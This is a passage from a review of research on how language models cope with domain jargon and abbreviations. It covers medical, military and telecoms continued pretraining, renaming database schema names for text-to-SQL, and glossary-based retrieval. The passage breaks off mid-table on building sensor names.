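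Jia and colleagues suggest that practitioners could estimate how a model will perform in a medical subspecialty by examining the model's training text. Exceptions like AMA show that counts from this text, like distance scores, can guide testing but not replace it.

### What medical training adds

The second prediction is that more exposure will help. Jia and colleagues gave the MedLingo questions to seven models with extra medical training and compared each with the model its developers started from.

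| Medical model | Extra training text | Starting model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLaMA 13B | Hospital notes, medical papers | LLaMA 2 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Meditron, smaller version | Medical papers, clinical guidelines | LLaMA 2 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Meditron 70B | Medical papers, clinical guidelines | LLaMA 2 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Chat transcripts, medical papers, exam questions | LLaMA 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
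| MedAlpaca 7B | Open medical datasets | Alpaca | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Undisclosed | LLaMA 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Undisclosed | LLaMA 3 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

MeLLaMA is the best evidence for this view. With 13 billion parameters, it matched LLaMA 3 70B, a newer model more than five times its size. It was also the only one of the seven models whose listed training text included hospital notes. It did especially well on jargon that is common in notes but rare online.

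However, MeLLaMA's training text included notes from MIMIC-IV, which is also the source of MedLingo's abbreviations. The test therefore shows how well a model learns the shorthand of a hospital whose notes it has already seen. That is the right test for a hospital that wants a model to read its own records, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would work at another hospital.

With only 100 questions, the smaller differences mean little. A score of 0.64 has a margin of error of about nine points either way. MeLLaMA's gain of 23 points is too large to be luck, but OpenBioLLM 70B's loss amounts to three questions. (The scores given for LLaMA 3 are also the same as those the study reports for the later LLaMA 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B. If those are the models it used, the comparison is slightly unfair to OpenBioLLM.)

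### Why newer models gain less

Every model in the table that started from LLaMA 2 improved by at least seven points, but neither of those that started from LLaMA 3 improved at all. This is most likely because LLaMA 3's original training already covered most of what the medical training could add. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, while the collection that Jia and colleagues list for the first LLaMA models has 1.2 trillion. Medical papers are widely available online, so LLaMA 3's original training data probably included many of them, and training on them again adds less than the first time.

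Hospital notes are different because they are mostly not online. No LLaMA 3-based model in this comparison was known to have been trained on hospital notes, so the results don't show that such training has stopped working. They suggest that developers should stop relying on medical papers to teach models clinical shorthand.

A 2020 finding cited in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) supports this reading: continued pretraining helps most when text in the new field is very different from the original training text. As general training collections grow, published medical text becomes more similar to them, while ward notes remain about as different as before.

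More varied text from the web might help a little. Jia and colleagues found that the best source depends on the abbreviation. Research papers made up 96% of the relevant documents for DLP (dyslipidemia), patient forums 61% for Abx (antibiotics), and medical encyclopedias and dictionaries 47% for EOMI. But personal blogs and commercial health sites, which also use clinical shorthand, were among the main sources of debunked medical claims.

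Newer evidence is less favourable to medical training. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical text. In one test, the model is given a term from a hospital record and must choose the right definition from five. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

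In the other test, the models judge whether a layperson would be unlikely to understand the term as used in the record. Half the answers are yes, so guessing would score 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%. Of the 368 cases that only the general model got right, 367 were ordinary terms that the medical model called jargon. The medical model was also more confident in its answers, especially the wrong ones.

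This test covers only one fine-tuned model, and it measures whether the model knows what laypeople find difficult, which is different from knowing what a term means. Still, the result is a reason for caution about fine-tuning on medical text in general. The model seems to have learned that words in a medical record are usually specialised, which is true but doesn't help it understand them. Keng and Sun closed the gap with the general model by reducing the influence of a few internal components, without retraining the rest, so the fine-tuned model apparently still had the knowledge.

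*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) also found that BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM did worse than their general counterparts at judging reports of clinical trials. The task is mostly finding information in the supplied text, so extra medical knowledge helps little and any damage to general reading skill will hurt performance.

### Private records and small local models

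The most useful training text is also the hardest to obtain. Hospitals can't publish their notes, and agreements that give researchers access often forbid them to send the notes to an outside company's model.

Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-3 expand the acronyms in the public CASI dataset, then training PubMedBERT, a much smaller model, on its answers. They could then run the small model on private hospital records without sending anything to OpenAI. It scored 78% on records from MIMIC-III, an earlier collection, compared with 74% for a model pretrained on those records. On CASI, it scored 90%, four points higher than GPT-3. However, the method works only for abbreviations that appear in some public dataset, so it can't teach a model shorthand that only one ward uses.

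Privacy is also a reason to train. *Clinical Insights* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2024), a review of medical language models, recommends open models that a hospital can run on its own servers and adapt to its confidential data. Such models are often small, because large ones need expensive hardware, and small models have the most to gain from specialised training.

In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) measured that gain for German medicine. They used a classifier to pick out 7.3 million medical documents from a German web collection, then continued the pretraining of three models. On four sets of medical exam questions, Mistral 7B's average score rose 6.6 points, from 49.7% to 56.3%. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters and started at 71.9%, gained only 1.6 points.

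The extra training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. To restore it, the researchers merged each trained model with its original by blending their parameters. Merging also raised the total gain for Mistral Small, the 24-billion-parameter model, to 3.0 points. The two models' errors fell by similar proportions, about 13% for Mistral 7B and 11% for Mistral Small. The merged models still sometimes mixed languages and gave longer answers than necessary.

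The best 7-billion-parameter model, built from Qwen2.5, reached 65.3% after training and merging, well below the 71.9% that Mistral Small scored with no medical training. A hospital with the hardware to run Mistral Small, the larger model, would do better to start with it.

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), the same group studied what a model learns first. They trained eight small Qwen models on the same German text and tested each one at 18 points during training. They used exam questions to measure knowledge, and had GPT-5-mini choose between the answers of the trained and original models to measure quality. The typical model made 90% of its eventual gain in judged quality after 1.7 billion tokens of medical text, and 90% of its gain in exam scores after 3.5 billion.

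The timing estimates are imprecise, and with so few models the difference falls just short of statistical significance. But more detailed scores show the same pattern. Clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy was still improving at the end. On a test graded on criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models scored higher at the end than at the start.

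A model that has begun to write like a clinician will impress the clinicians who try it, possibly well before it can be trusted to read their notes. Developers training a model on operational language should therefore test its understanding of specific terms before they decide it has had enough training.

### The Army's models

Defence organisations have similar reasons to train their own models, since much of their text is classified. In 2022, analysts at a US Army research centre used T0, a small open model, to summarise documents from a large field experiment. T0 handled Army jargon and descriptions of equipment poorly. The analysts couldn't switch to a commercial service because they worked on classified networks.

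*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how the centre then collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens of text, and used them to train three generations of a model called TRACLM. For the third generation, the centre used another language model to turn the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, which it mixed with 300,000 general examples.

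One exchange shows the benefit of this training. The researchers asked how a brigade could keep receiving "Class III and Class V" as its units advanced. The answer from Zephyr, a general model built from the same base model as the third TRACLM, treated these as consumables and repair parts. TRACLM's answer correctly identified them as fuel and ammunition. The ordinary meanings of the words don't indicate what each class contains, so a model must have learned the Army's list or be given it.

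On 577 questions from Army courses and exams, the three generations scored 31%, 58% and 70%. Training explains only part of the improvement, because the centre also switched to a better starting model each time. A fairer comparison for the third generation is Mistral 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model from the same family, which scored 61%.

Llama 3 8B, which had no special Army training, scored 73%. Its margin over TRACLM is within sampling error, but the Army team could now get about the same exam score from a free download as from the model it had spent months on. TRACLM still scored clearly higher on one of the other Army tests, which involves determining whether one sentence correctly follows another.

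The strongest practical objection to training is that each new base model may wipe out the advantage of the last specialised one, and the team then has to train again to get ahead. The computing is fairly quick. The third TRACLM took 26 hours on a four-processor workstation, or about 72 hours including the time to generate the questions. Collecting good text, checking it and testing the result take much longer. However, teams can reuse the text and the tests, so a well-kept dataset is likely to stay useful longer than any model trained on it.

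### SALUTE

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in three stages. They first continued its pretraining on 107 million tokens of public US military doctrine and government documents. They then fine-tuned it on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defence news, mixed with general examples. Finally, they used pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one, a method called preference training.

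They tested versions with different stages left out, using 973 multiple-choice questions on passages that they had kept out of the training data.

| Training stages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.0% |
| Continued pretraining | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 80.3% |
| Continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 85.1% |
| Fine-tuning, preference training | 84.6% |
| All three | 86.0% |

The full model also beat Qwen3-30B, a general model nearly four times its size, which scored 78.1%. GPT-5 scored 92.2% with no special training, but it had an advantage because Park and colleagues had used it to decide which questions to keep.

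Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning and preference training. With both in place, continued pretraining added only 1.4 points, or about 14 questions. Training on raw doctrine seems to help much less than training on answering questions about it. Some of the specialised model's gain probably comes from familiarity with the style of the test questions, because the same automated process wrote the fine-tuning examples and the original versions of those questions.

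The average score on five tests of general ability fell from 64.0% for the starting model to 61.1% after fine-tuning, then rose to 63.4% by the end. Park and colleagues had mixed general text and examples into every training stage to limit this loss.

Both military projects trained on doctrine, which is formal writing that explains its terms. Doctrine is a good source of official expansions for abbreviations, but it is very different from the clipped orders that soldiers send one another, and neither project tested models on those orders. A model that can explain a supply class in an exam may still misread a hurried request for supplies in that class, particularly if the unit has its own name for the item.

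### Telecoms

Telecoms engineers use a vast number of acronyms and parameter names, most of them defined in public standards. In *Tele-LLMs*, Maatouk, Chirino Ampudia and colleagues (2024) gathered about 2.7 billion tokens of telecoms text from research papers, standards, Wikipedia and other websites. They used it to continue pretraining a series of models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

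The researchers first tried LoRA, which takes less compute, leaving the original parameters alone and training a small set of additional ones. The smaller of two test models soon stopped improving, and the larger, LLaMA-3-8B, hardly changed. Retraining all the parameters worked better, though the researchers report only one group of LoRA settings, and others might have done more. Two passes through the text were about right for LLaMA-3-8B. After that, it began to memorise details of the training documents that didn't help it with new ones.

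To test the results, the researchers had Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, write 750,000 questions from the papers, standards and Wikipedia articles. The same model then judged the answers, which gave the following scores for four of the series:

| Starting model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 13.6% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 26.7% |
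| LLaMA-3-8B | 24.6% | 29.6% |

Every model improved, but the best still got seven in ten questions wrong. TinyLlama's results also show that perplexity is a weak measure of understanding. Its perplexity on the correct answers fell from 230 to 9, meaning it predicted telecoms text much better, but it answered only three more questions per hundred correctly.

The models lost very little general ability. LLaMA-3-8B fell from 62.1% to 61.6% on a broad test of knowledge but rose from 14% to 24% on school mathematics problems. The researchers attributed the mathematics gain to the many equations in the telecoms text. They had mixed in 5% general text to prevent forgetting. Training the whole series took 5,000 processor-hours, or about 26 days on their eight processors.

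Maatouk and colleagues assume that their starting models had already been trained on most public telecoms text. In their account, continued pretraining helps by repeating that text in concentrated form, so that general knowledge no longer crowds it out. If so, the benefit should shrink as general models get better at retaining their training data. It should last longer for text that general models were never trained on, such as a company's own fault logs.

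Another drawback of private text is that its terms are often local and can change. Even public telecoms standards have this problem. Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Telco*, point out that the standards come in numbered releases and that general models often mix up information from different ones. Maatouk and colleagues trained on the latest version of each standard, so an engineer whose network runs an older release could get an answer that is correct only for a newer one.

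As with valve 3 at the two plants, more training on the same kind of text won't fix this unless the model can tell which release applies. Developers can label each training example with its release, and the model may learn to use the label. But this helps only if the label is also included when an engineer asks a question.

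## The case for rewriting names and abbreviations in plain words

Instead of retraining each new base model, a team can rewrite the input in words that are common in training data. On this view, a model misreads WtTp because the abbreviation keeps it from using what it learned about water temperature from thousands of documents. Someone who knows the system can write out "water temperature" once, and the change will help every model connected later, including commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

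Database names are the best test of this view because a schema has a limited number of names, and each normally means one thing. Databases are also well suited to paired tests.

### Three grades of naturalness

Luoma and Kumar (2025) collected nine real databases for *SNAILS* and wrote 503 questions about them, each with a correct answer in SQL, the standard language for database queries. Six of the databases hold plant and wildlife records from US national parks. The others cover car crashes, New York schools, and a sample company that the software firm SAP uses for training. The SAP database has 90,477 columns, so the researchers had to divide it into modules before a model could read the schema.

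The questions were new, so no model could have memorised the answers, but the databases may have been in some models' training data. An older Google model, which the researchers later dropped, correctly filled in a numeric code for a tree's position in the canopy, although its prompt contained no explanation of the code.

Luoma and Kumar sorted the names into three grades of naturalness:

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
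|---|---|---|
| Regular | Complete English words, or acronyms in common use such as GPS | ModelYear, service_name |
| Low | Abbreviations that a non-expert can usually work out | AccountChk, UsrQuery |
| Least | Names that a non-expert can't interpret without documentation | COGM_Act, AdCtTxIRWT |

A schema's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of Regular names plus half the share of Low names. The SAP database, with 24% Regular and 49% Low names, scores 0.49. The most natural of the park databases scores 0.84. Luoma and Kumar also trained a classifier to grade names and ran it on a public collection of more than 22,000 schemas. In about a third of the schemas, at least 10% of the names were graded Least.

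The next step was to write every name in all three grades. VegHeight, a Low name, became vegetation_height in the Regular version and VgHt in the Least version. GPT-3.5 shortened the names, guided by a few examples. Lengthening a name was harder because the missing letters had to be found elsewhere. A program looked up each name in the database's documentation, gave the surrounding text to a GPT model and asked for a name in complete words. A person then checked the result.

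In the schools database, this turned num_teach_inexp into number_of_teachers_inexperienced. The new name is easy to read, but it leaves out the documentation's definition of "inexperienced", which is fewer than four years in the position.

Some expansions add information that nobody could get from the original letters. ADALab, the research group behind the study, gives the example of an SAP table called ADOC, which became invoice_history. The experiment therefore measures the value of good documentation as well as plain wording.

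Each model received the schema with either the stored names or their Regular, Low or Least versions. A program then translated the names in the model's query back to the stored ones and ran the query on the unchanged database. The researchers read every query that returned the right data and rejected 41, about 2%. One of these used the table AHEM instead of OHEM and happened to get a matching result.

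### What plain names changed

The table shows execution accuracy over all the questions, calculated from the per-database scores in a longer technical report by Luoma and Kumar. The DIN-SQL system takes GPT-4o through the task in several steps. The last two rows show smaller open models, and CodeS was fine-tuned to write SQL.

| System | Stored names | Regular | Low | Least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
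| GPT-4o | 58% | 62% | 57% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 48% | 48% | 32% |
| DIN-SQL | 45% | 47% | 48% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 45% | 41% | 23% |
| CodeLlama (Phind version) | 27% | 35% | 27% | 11% |
| CodeS | 29% | 39% | 30% | 12% |

Heavy abbreviation lowered every system's score by 16 to 27 points compared with plain names. Light abbreviation did much less harm, and it did not hurt Gemini or DIN-SQL. Luoma and Kumar therefore advise database owners to deal with the most heavily abbreviated names first.

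They also describe the stronger models as less sensitive to naming. This is true of the proportion of correct answers lost between the Regular and Least versions, which was a little over a third for GPT-4o and 70% for CodeLlama. In percentage points, however, GPT-4o lost slightly more than GPT-3.5 did.

These losses overstate what most owners would gain from renaming, because few real schemas consist entirely of Least names. The better guide is the gain from replacing stored names with Regular ones, which was between 2 and 10 points. Much of that gain came from the SAP database, where GPT-4o rose from 57% to 69% and Gemini from 30% to 57%. All six systems improved on each of the three databases with a naturalness score below 0.69, but results were mixed on the better-named park databases.

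Renaming can make a name more natural to a human reader but worse for a particular model. After renaming, Gemini's accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on the records of invasive plants and from 72% to 42% on the records of fire management. Part of the cause may be that some models drop the word "table" from names, as Luoma and Kumar noticed. The park databases contain many names like tbl_Deadwood, which becomes table_deadwood in plain words. If a model shortens this to "deadwood", the query fails.

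Many errors also remain when names are plain. On the crash database, GPT-4o got only 39% of the questions right even with Regular names. Most of the questions there that involve several tables require matching records on more than one column at once, and plain names don't make that simpler. Across all questions and versions, the rank correlation between naturalness and a correct result was only 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the system.

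### Natural views

Few organisations can rename the columns of a working database, because other software depends on the old names. Luoma and Kumar propose natural views, which are saved queries that behave like tables but have plain-word column names. In one of their examples, the view shows the MPD column of tbl_Deadwood as Midpoint_Diameter. The language model sees only the view. Existing programs keep using MPD, and the database doesn't have to store anything twice.

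An owner needs permission to create views, and the database must be able to store them in a separate area so that their names don't clash with those of the real tables. Where that isn't possible, a program between the model and the database can swap the names in both directions, as in the experiment. A simple find-and-replace isn't safe because one name may form part of another, so Luoma and Kumar had to write a parser to identify the names in a query.

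### Making good names worse

Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *SQLMorph*. They used a language model to heavily abbreviate the names in BIRD, a popular public test in which about 80% of the names are natural, into forms like WtTp. They could also abbreviate the names mentioned in a question. One altered question is about the average number of "bnds" of "atms with the Elmt iodine".

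They tested three systems for writing SQL, all running on GPT-4o, with 1,534 questions about 11 databases. The changes in execution accuracy were:

| Abbreviated part | CHESS | MAC-SQL | DIN-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −7.0% | −11.1% | −9.2% |
| Schema only | −6.7% | −9.7% | −23.4% |
| Both | −8.8% | −11.7% | −23.9% |

Malekpour and colleagues write in their abstract that heavy abbreviation cut accuracy by up to 17%. That doesn't match the largest fall in these results, and they don't explain the difference. The percentages in the table are relative falls, based only on the questions each system had answered correctly with the original wording. DIN-SQL had answered 904 correctly and then got about 216 of those wrong. That is a fall of 14 percentage points on the full set if none of its earlier mistakes turned into correct answers.

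Starting from correct answers also exaggerates the damage a little, because a system whose answers vary between runs will get some of them wrong the next time even when nothing has changed.

DIN-SQL did no better when the question used much the same abbreviations as the schema. Shared abbreviations should have helped if the only difficulty were matching the question's words to the schema's. The abbreviations probably also make it harder to tell what a column contains.

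The three systems ran on the same model, yet DIN-SQL lost more than three times as much as CHESS when only the schema changed. CHESS searches the database for values mentioned in the question and tests several candidate queries before choosing one, which probably gives it other clues to a column's meaning. An organisation with good software around its model may therefore gain less from renaming.

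### Automating the expansion

A large database has thousands of names, so a program has to do most of the expanding. Zhang and colleagues introduced the first widely used test of this, NameGuess, in 2023. They took readable column names from the open data of San Francisco, Chicago and Los Angeles, used a program to abbreviate them, and asked models to recover the originals. GPT-4 got 69.3% exactly right, compared with 43.4% for people.

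Cai, Sheen and Doan (2025), in *Columbo*, object that many of these abbreviations are unrealistic because the program dropped, shuffled or replaced letters at random. It could turn "area" into "r" and "medical" into "mmj". They put together four more datasets in which people had written the abbreviations. These cover finance, universities, environmental science and a sample business database from Microsoft.

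They also object to exact-match scoring, which counts "picture credit" as wrong if the reference is "photo credit". When they reran the NameGuess method with GPT-4o and accepted synonyms, its score on the original city data rose from 70.5% to 81.5%. The human score of 43.4% is probably too low for the same reason.

NameGuess gives the model ten column names at a time and a few examples, without even the name of the table. Columbo adds context in three steps:

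1. The model sorts the tables into groups and writes a short summary of each table and group.
2. It expands the column names with the table's name and the summaries of related tables in view. It has to split each name into parts and expand them one at a time, so eSal becomes "e" and "Sal", then "employee" and "salary".
3. A program looks for parts that the model has expanded in more than one way, such as "dt" as both "date" and "data". The model then decides whether one meaning should apply everywhere.

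The third step makes sense because people tend to reuse their abbreviations within a system, as Waterworth and colleagues saw in the sensor names of individual buildings. Columbo leaves single letters out of this step because "e" could mean "employee" in one column and "electronic" in another.

On the four datasets with human abbreviations, the NameGuess method scored between 63.2% and 73.8%, and Columbo scored between 87.6% and 93.3%. On the city data, Columbo raised the score only from 81.5% to 85.2%. This supports the objection about realism, because a model can use context to recover an abbreviation that a person chose for a reason, but context helps little with letters that a program has scrambled. An environmental data archive now uses Columbo on its tables.

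### Testing a new name before using it

A good expansion in English isn't necessarily a good name for a model to work with. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EGREFINE*, therefore judge each new name by whether it leads to more correct queries. Their method needs a set of typical questions with correct SQL answers, which an organisation might take from its analysts' past work.

A language model first screens the schema for column names that could confuse a system that writes SQL. For each column, the model is given the table's name, the neighbouring columns and five sample rows. Wang and colleagues give the example of a toxicology database with a column called "label", which records whether a compound is carcinogenic. A check for abbreviations would miss this name because "label" is an ordinary English word.

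The model then proposes three new names for each column it has picked out, using 20 sample values as a guide. The program creates a temporary view for each proposal and runs every question that involves the column through two SQL-writing systems, DIN-SQL and a simpler one called C3. The score of a name is the average accuracy of the two. The best proposal replaces the old name only if:

score(new name) − score(old name) ≥ 0.05

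The paper does not follow "label" beyond the screening step, but a hypothetical continuation can illustrate the test. Suppose 20 questions use the column, which marks carcinogenic compounds with a plus sign and the rest with a minus sign.

| Name | C3 | DIN-SQL | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 60% | – |
| carcinogenicity | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 75% | +15 points |
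| is_carcinogenic | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 45% | −15 points |
| toxicity_class | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 62.5% | +2.5 points |

The test selects carcinogenicity, although a person might well prefer is_carcinogenic. The latter suggests that the column contains yes/no values, so a model may search for "yes" and find nothing. If toxicity_class had been the best proposal, the column would have remained "label", because a gain of 2.5 points is below the threshold.

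In the last step, the program puts the accepted names into permanent views. Views suit questions that only read data. A system that also changes records would need more work, because databases don't always allow changes through a view.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 2,853 questions about databases whose names other researchers had deliberately abbreviated. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, for every step. They did not use MAC-SQL, which divides a task among several copies of the model, to choose the names.

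| Names | C3 | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.8% | 80.4% | 63.8% |
| Abbreviated | 70.9% | 76.7% | 59.6% |
| Model's first proposal, untested | 72.3% | 75.9% | 57.2% |
| EGREFINE | 73.4% | 79.2% | 60.2% |

Two of the three systems did worse with the untested names than with the abbreviations. Across the experiments, the model's top choice of name was replaced after testing for 60% to 80% of the columns, usually with the old name. EGREFINE renamed only 81 of 1,985 columns. The same new names helped a smaller model about twice as much, raising its accuracy with DIN-SQL by 5 points.

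Even a correct expansion can cause errors. When "gf" became government_form, MAC-SQL wrongly answered a question about how many types of government there are in Africa because its query didn't count them. The clearer name apparently led it to reorganise the whole query.

On BIRD, where most names are already good, EGREFINE renamed 28 of 798 columns, and the three systems gained between 0.2 and 1.2 points. DIN-SQL's improvement came mostly from the 126 questions that use a renamed column. C3 and MAC-SQL did slightly worse on those questions, so their small overall gains must have come from questions that don't use the new names, which looks more like noise than a benefit of renaming. Wang and colleagues also report a gain of 1.04 points on 96 fresh questions, a difference of only one question.

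The method also helps least on the hardest databases. On BEAVER, a test built from company data warehouses, C3 and DIN-SQL each got only 7 of 88 questions right before any renaming. That was too few correct answers to distinguish good names from bad ones, so EGREFINE kept every old name.

### When the expansion is wrong

The main objection to rewriting is that it can hide uncertainty about what a name means. A careful reader who is unsure of an abbreviation can check it, but once a program has replaced it with an ordinary phrase, readers have no reason to check, even if the phrase is wrong. At Columbo's accuracy on real abbreviations, a database with 500 columns would end up with roughly 35 to 60 wrong names. Columbo's third step could also spread a single mistake to every column that shares an abbreviation.

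EGREFINE seems to have produced two errors of this kind. One of the BIRD databases describes Czech districts in columns with opaque names, and the method renamed A12 to population_density and A16 to total_population. According to the documentation of the original data, released for a data-mining contest in 1999, A12 is the unemployment rate in 1995 and A16 is the number of crimes in 1996. A user who asks for population density would now get unemployment figures labeled population_density.

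Both names had passed the test. The score for A12 rose from 0.25 to 0.50, and the score for A16 from 0 to 0.25. Scores that move in quarters could come from just two questions and two systems, in which case one extra correct answer was enough to pass. A stricter version of the method could require more questions before accepting a name, but rarely used columns would then keep their old names.

People who favour rewriting can reply that the doubt was of little use anyway. A model given the name A12 has to guess what it means, and it usually does so without flagging the guess. In SNAILS, the prompt told the models to return only SQL, so they could not express uncertainty, and their bad guesses became wrong queries. Rewriting puts the guesses in a list that someone who knows the data can check before anyone relies on it. The view's definition also keeps the old name, so a suspicious user can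 trace a column back to its source.

This is a good reply if someone reads the list. It is better if the expansions come from documentation, as they did in SNAILS, because the program then has much less to infer. The right answers for the Czech districts were already written down, but EGREFINE worked from the neighbouring names and the values in the column, and many descriptions can fit a column of plausible numbers.

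The reply is much weaker for clinical notes. Someone has to interpret a column name only once, and that interpretation holds for every query. In a note, the meaning of "Pt" can change from one line to the next, so a program has to expand each instance separately, and no hospital has the staff to check every expansion in every note.

One way around this is to keep the original text alongside the expansion. *ACE-ICD* (2025) does this for clinical coding, which assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes to patient records. A language model makes a second copy of each training note with the acronyms written out. The coding model trains on both copies and is penalised for assigning them different codes. On hospital records from MIMIC-III, this beat the best earlier results for both common and rare codes. A wrong expansion can still mislead the model during training, but the doctor's original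 wording stays in the training data.

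## The case for supplying meanings at run time

Training can teach a model only the abbreviations in its training text, and rewriting a name works only if someone can interpret the original. A lot of operational language meets neither condition because people use it only at a single company or site, so no public text explains it and even a good guess from the letters will often be wrong. On this view, the system should look up the meaning when someone asks a question and give it to the model along with the question.

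No model, however capable, can tell from the words "close vlv 3" alone which plant it is working in, but looking up the plant's equipment list and adding it to the request provides that information. In the earlier notation, this puts z (the plant) into the input, so the model can use p(y | x, z) instead of an average over plants.

A glossary is also easy to correct. An engineer can fix a wrong entry in a minute, and the fix applies to the next question, whichever model answers it. But a glossary helps only if it contains the right entry and the system looks it up.

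### Looking up jargon before searching

Developers often give a model private information through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system splits a company's documents into passages and stores an embedding of each one. When someone asks a question, it finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and passes them to the model.

Misread jargon can lead a search to the wrong documents, and checking the answer afterwards then does little good. *Golden-Retriever* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a system developed with the data storage company Western Digital, and gives the example of a question about the "PUC architecture" of a memory chip. A standard RAG system took PUC to mean "Process-Unit-Controller", but it stands for "Peripheral Under Cell", a layout with the control circuits beneath the memory cells.

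Golden-Retriever therefore deals with the jargon before it searches:

1. A language model lists all the jargon and abbreviations in the question.
2. The model picks the subject area from a fixed list. "RAG" itself could mean retrieval-augmented generation in computing or recombination-activating gene in genetics.
3. An ordinary program looks up the listed terms in the company's jargon dictionary.
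4. A template adds the subject area and the definitions to the question.
5. The system searches the documents with this longer question, and the model answers from what it finds.

If a term isn't in the dictionary, the system abstains. It tells the user to check the spelling or ask the person in charge of the dictionary to add the term.

An and colleagues tested the system on 58 questions from six quizzes for newly hired engineers. The table shows the average number of correct answers over five attempts.

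| Model | No documents | Plain RAG | Golden-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.2 | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23.0 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Shisa (based on Llama 3 70B) | 21.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |

Llama 3's reported gain of 40.7% over plain RAG is a relative increase, from 47% of questions right to 66%. Guessing would score between 14.5 and 29, depending on how many questions were true/false, so some of the lower scores may not be much better than chance.

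The gain was also uneven. Eight of Llama 3's 11 extra correct answers came from two quizzes on which plain RAG had got only 3 of 20 questions right. On another quiz, plain RAG already had a perfect score. The dictionary may not account for the whole gain, because Golden-Retriever also adds summaries of the company's slides and other documents to the material it searches.

The first step is probably the weakest. To test it, the researchers put random strings of letters into question templates and checked whether the models listed them all. When a question had only one string, Llama 3 listed it 70% of the time and Shisa 50%. Mixtral listed every string in questions with up to three, but its success rate fell to 70% with four.

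Random letters are also the easy case, since they are obviously not words. "Class V" looks like ordinary English, and the Army's general-purpose model took it to mean repair parts instead of ammunition. The program looks up only the terms the model lists, so it would miss "Class V" if the model didn't list it.

Other systems rely less on this step. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), a study of how to combine retrieval methods, systems for internal company documents commonly use keyword search alongside embeddings, because general embeddings cover internal acronyms and code names poorly. A keyword search can find every document that contains "PUC" even if the model doesn't know the term, and one of those documents may define it. A developer can also include the whole glossary in every request if it is short enough, so that the model doesn't have to notice which terms it doesn't know.

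### A term from one company

Many workplace terms aren't in any glossary. Staff learn them by seeing colleagues use them, and software can try to learn them from records of past work. *X-SYNTH* (Raghavan, Nychis and Murty, 2026) tested this with five sales staff at a large, unnamed company. All three researchers work for Workfabric AI, which built the system.

In X-SYNTH, the task was to spot a business opportunity in records of computer activity before the seller had filed it. Over 25 working days, software recorded what was on each person's screen, what they did and how long they spent on it. X-SYNTH scores each record by how much attention the seller gave it and by how relevant it is to the request, multiplies the two scores, and gives the top records to a language model.

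One seller received an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO" and a contract attached. Without X-SYNTH, Claude Opus 4.6 understood the rest of the exchange but marked both abbreviations as unknown. It reasoned that FZ could be a document type, a system or a process step, and finally answered that there were no new opportunities to file.

X-SYNTH used 47 earlier interactions to infer that FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for a new opportunity record. It inferred from the same sender's earlier messages that PO meant purchase order. It then recommended filing the opportunity with the details from the attached contract.

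The case shows that such terms exist and that records of their use can reveal what they mean without a glossary. A newer model would have the same trouble with FZ unless it had access to the company's records. But this is a single case, and the system's developers chose it, so it can't show how often this happens.

The study's overall results don't show it either. Opus found 20 of the 210 real opportunities on its own and 130 with X-SYNTH, while its false leads fell from 50 to 30. Raghavan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to company vocabulary, but they don't count how many of the 110 extra opportunities depended on it. X-SYNTH also brought together evidence from several days of work, which would help even if every word were familiar. (The study gives Opus a false-lead rate of 90.5% without X-SYNTH. By its own counts, 50 of the 70 leads were false, or 71%.)

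The comparison also leaves out the much simpler remedy of telling Opus what FZ means. The model's reasoning had already identified this gap, so a one-line glossary entry or a question to the seller might have been enough. Without either, a seller who read only the final answer would have mistaken Opus's unfamiliarity with the term for a judgement about the deal.

X-SYNTH saves people the work of writing a glossary, but it requires an employer to record roughly 1,000 interactions per worker per day, including the text on the screen. Some workplaces will find a glossary easier to accept.

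### Building sensor names

Large buildings have the same problem on a bigger scale. One commercial site can have thousands of devices and tens of thousands of data points, according to *Automated Brick Schema Knowledge Graph Completion Across Buildings* (Ma, Huseynov and colleagues, 2026). Software that finds faults or saves energy has to know what each point measures or controls.

Brick is an open ontology for buildings, which means it formally describes the kinds of things in them and how those things relate to each other. Once someone has matched a building's local names to Brick's classes, software written for Brick can find the points it needs without relying on those names.

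Ma and colleagues give the example AHU3_SAT_SP, which has three parts:

| Part | Expansion | What it contributes |
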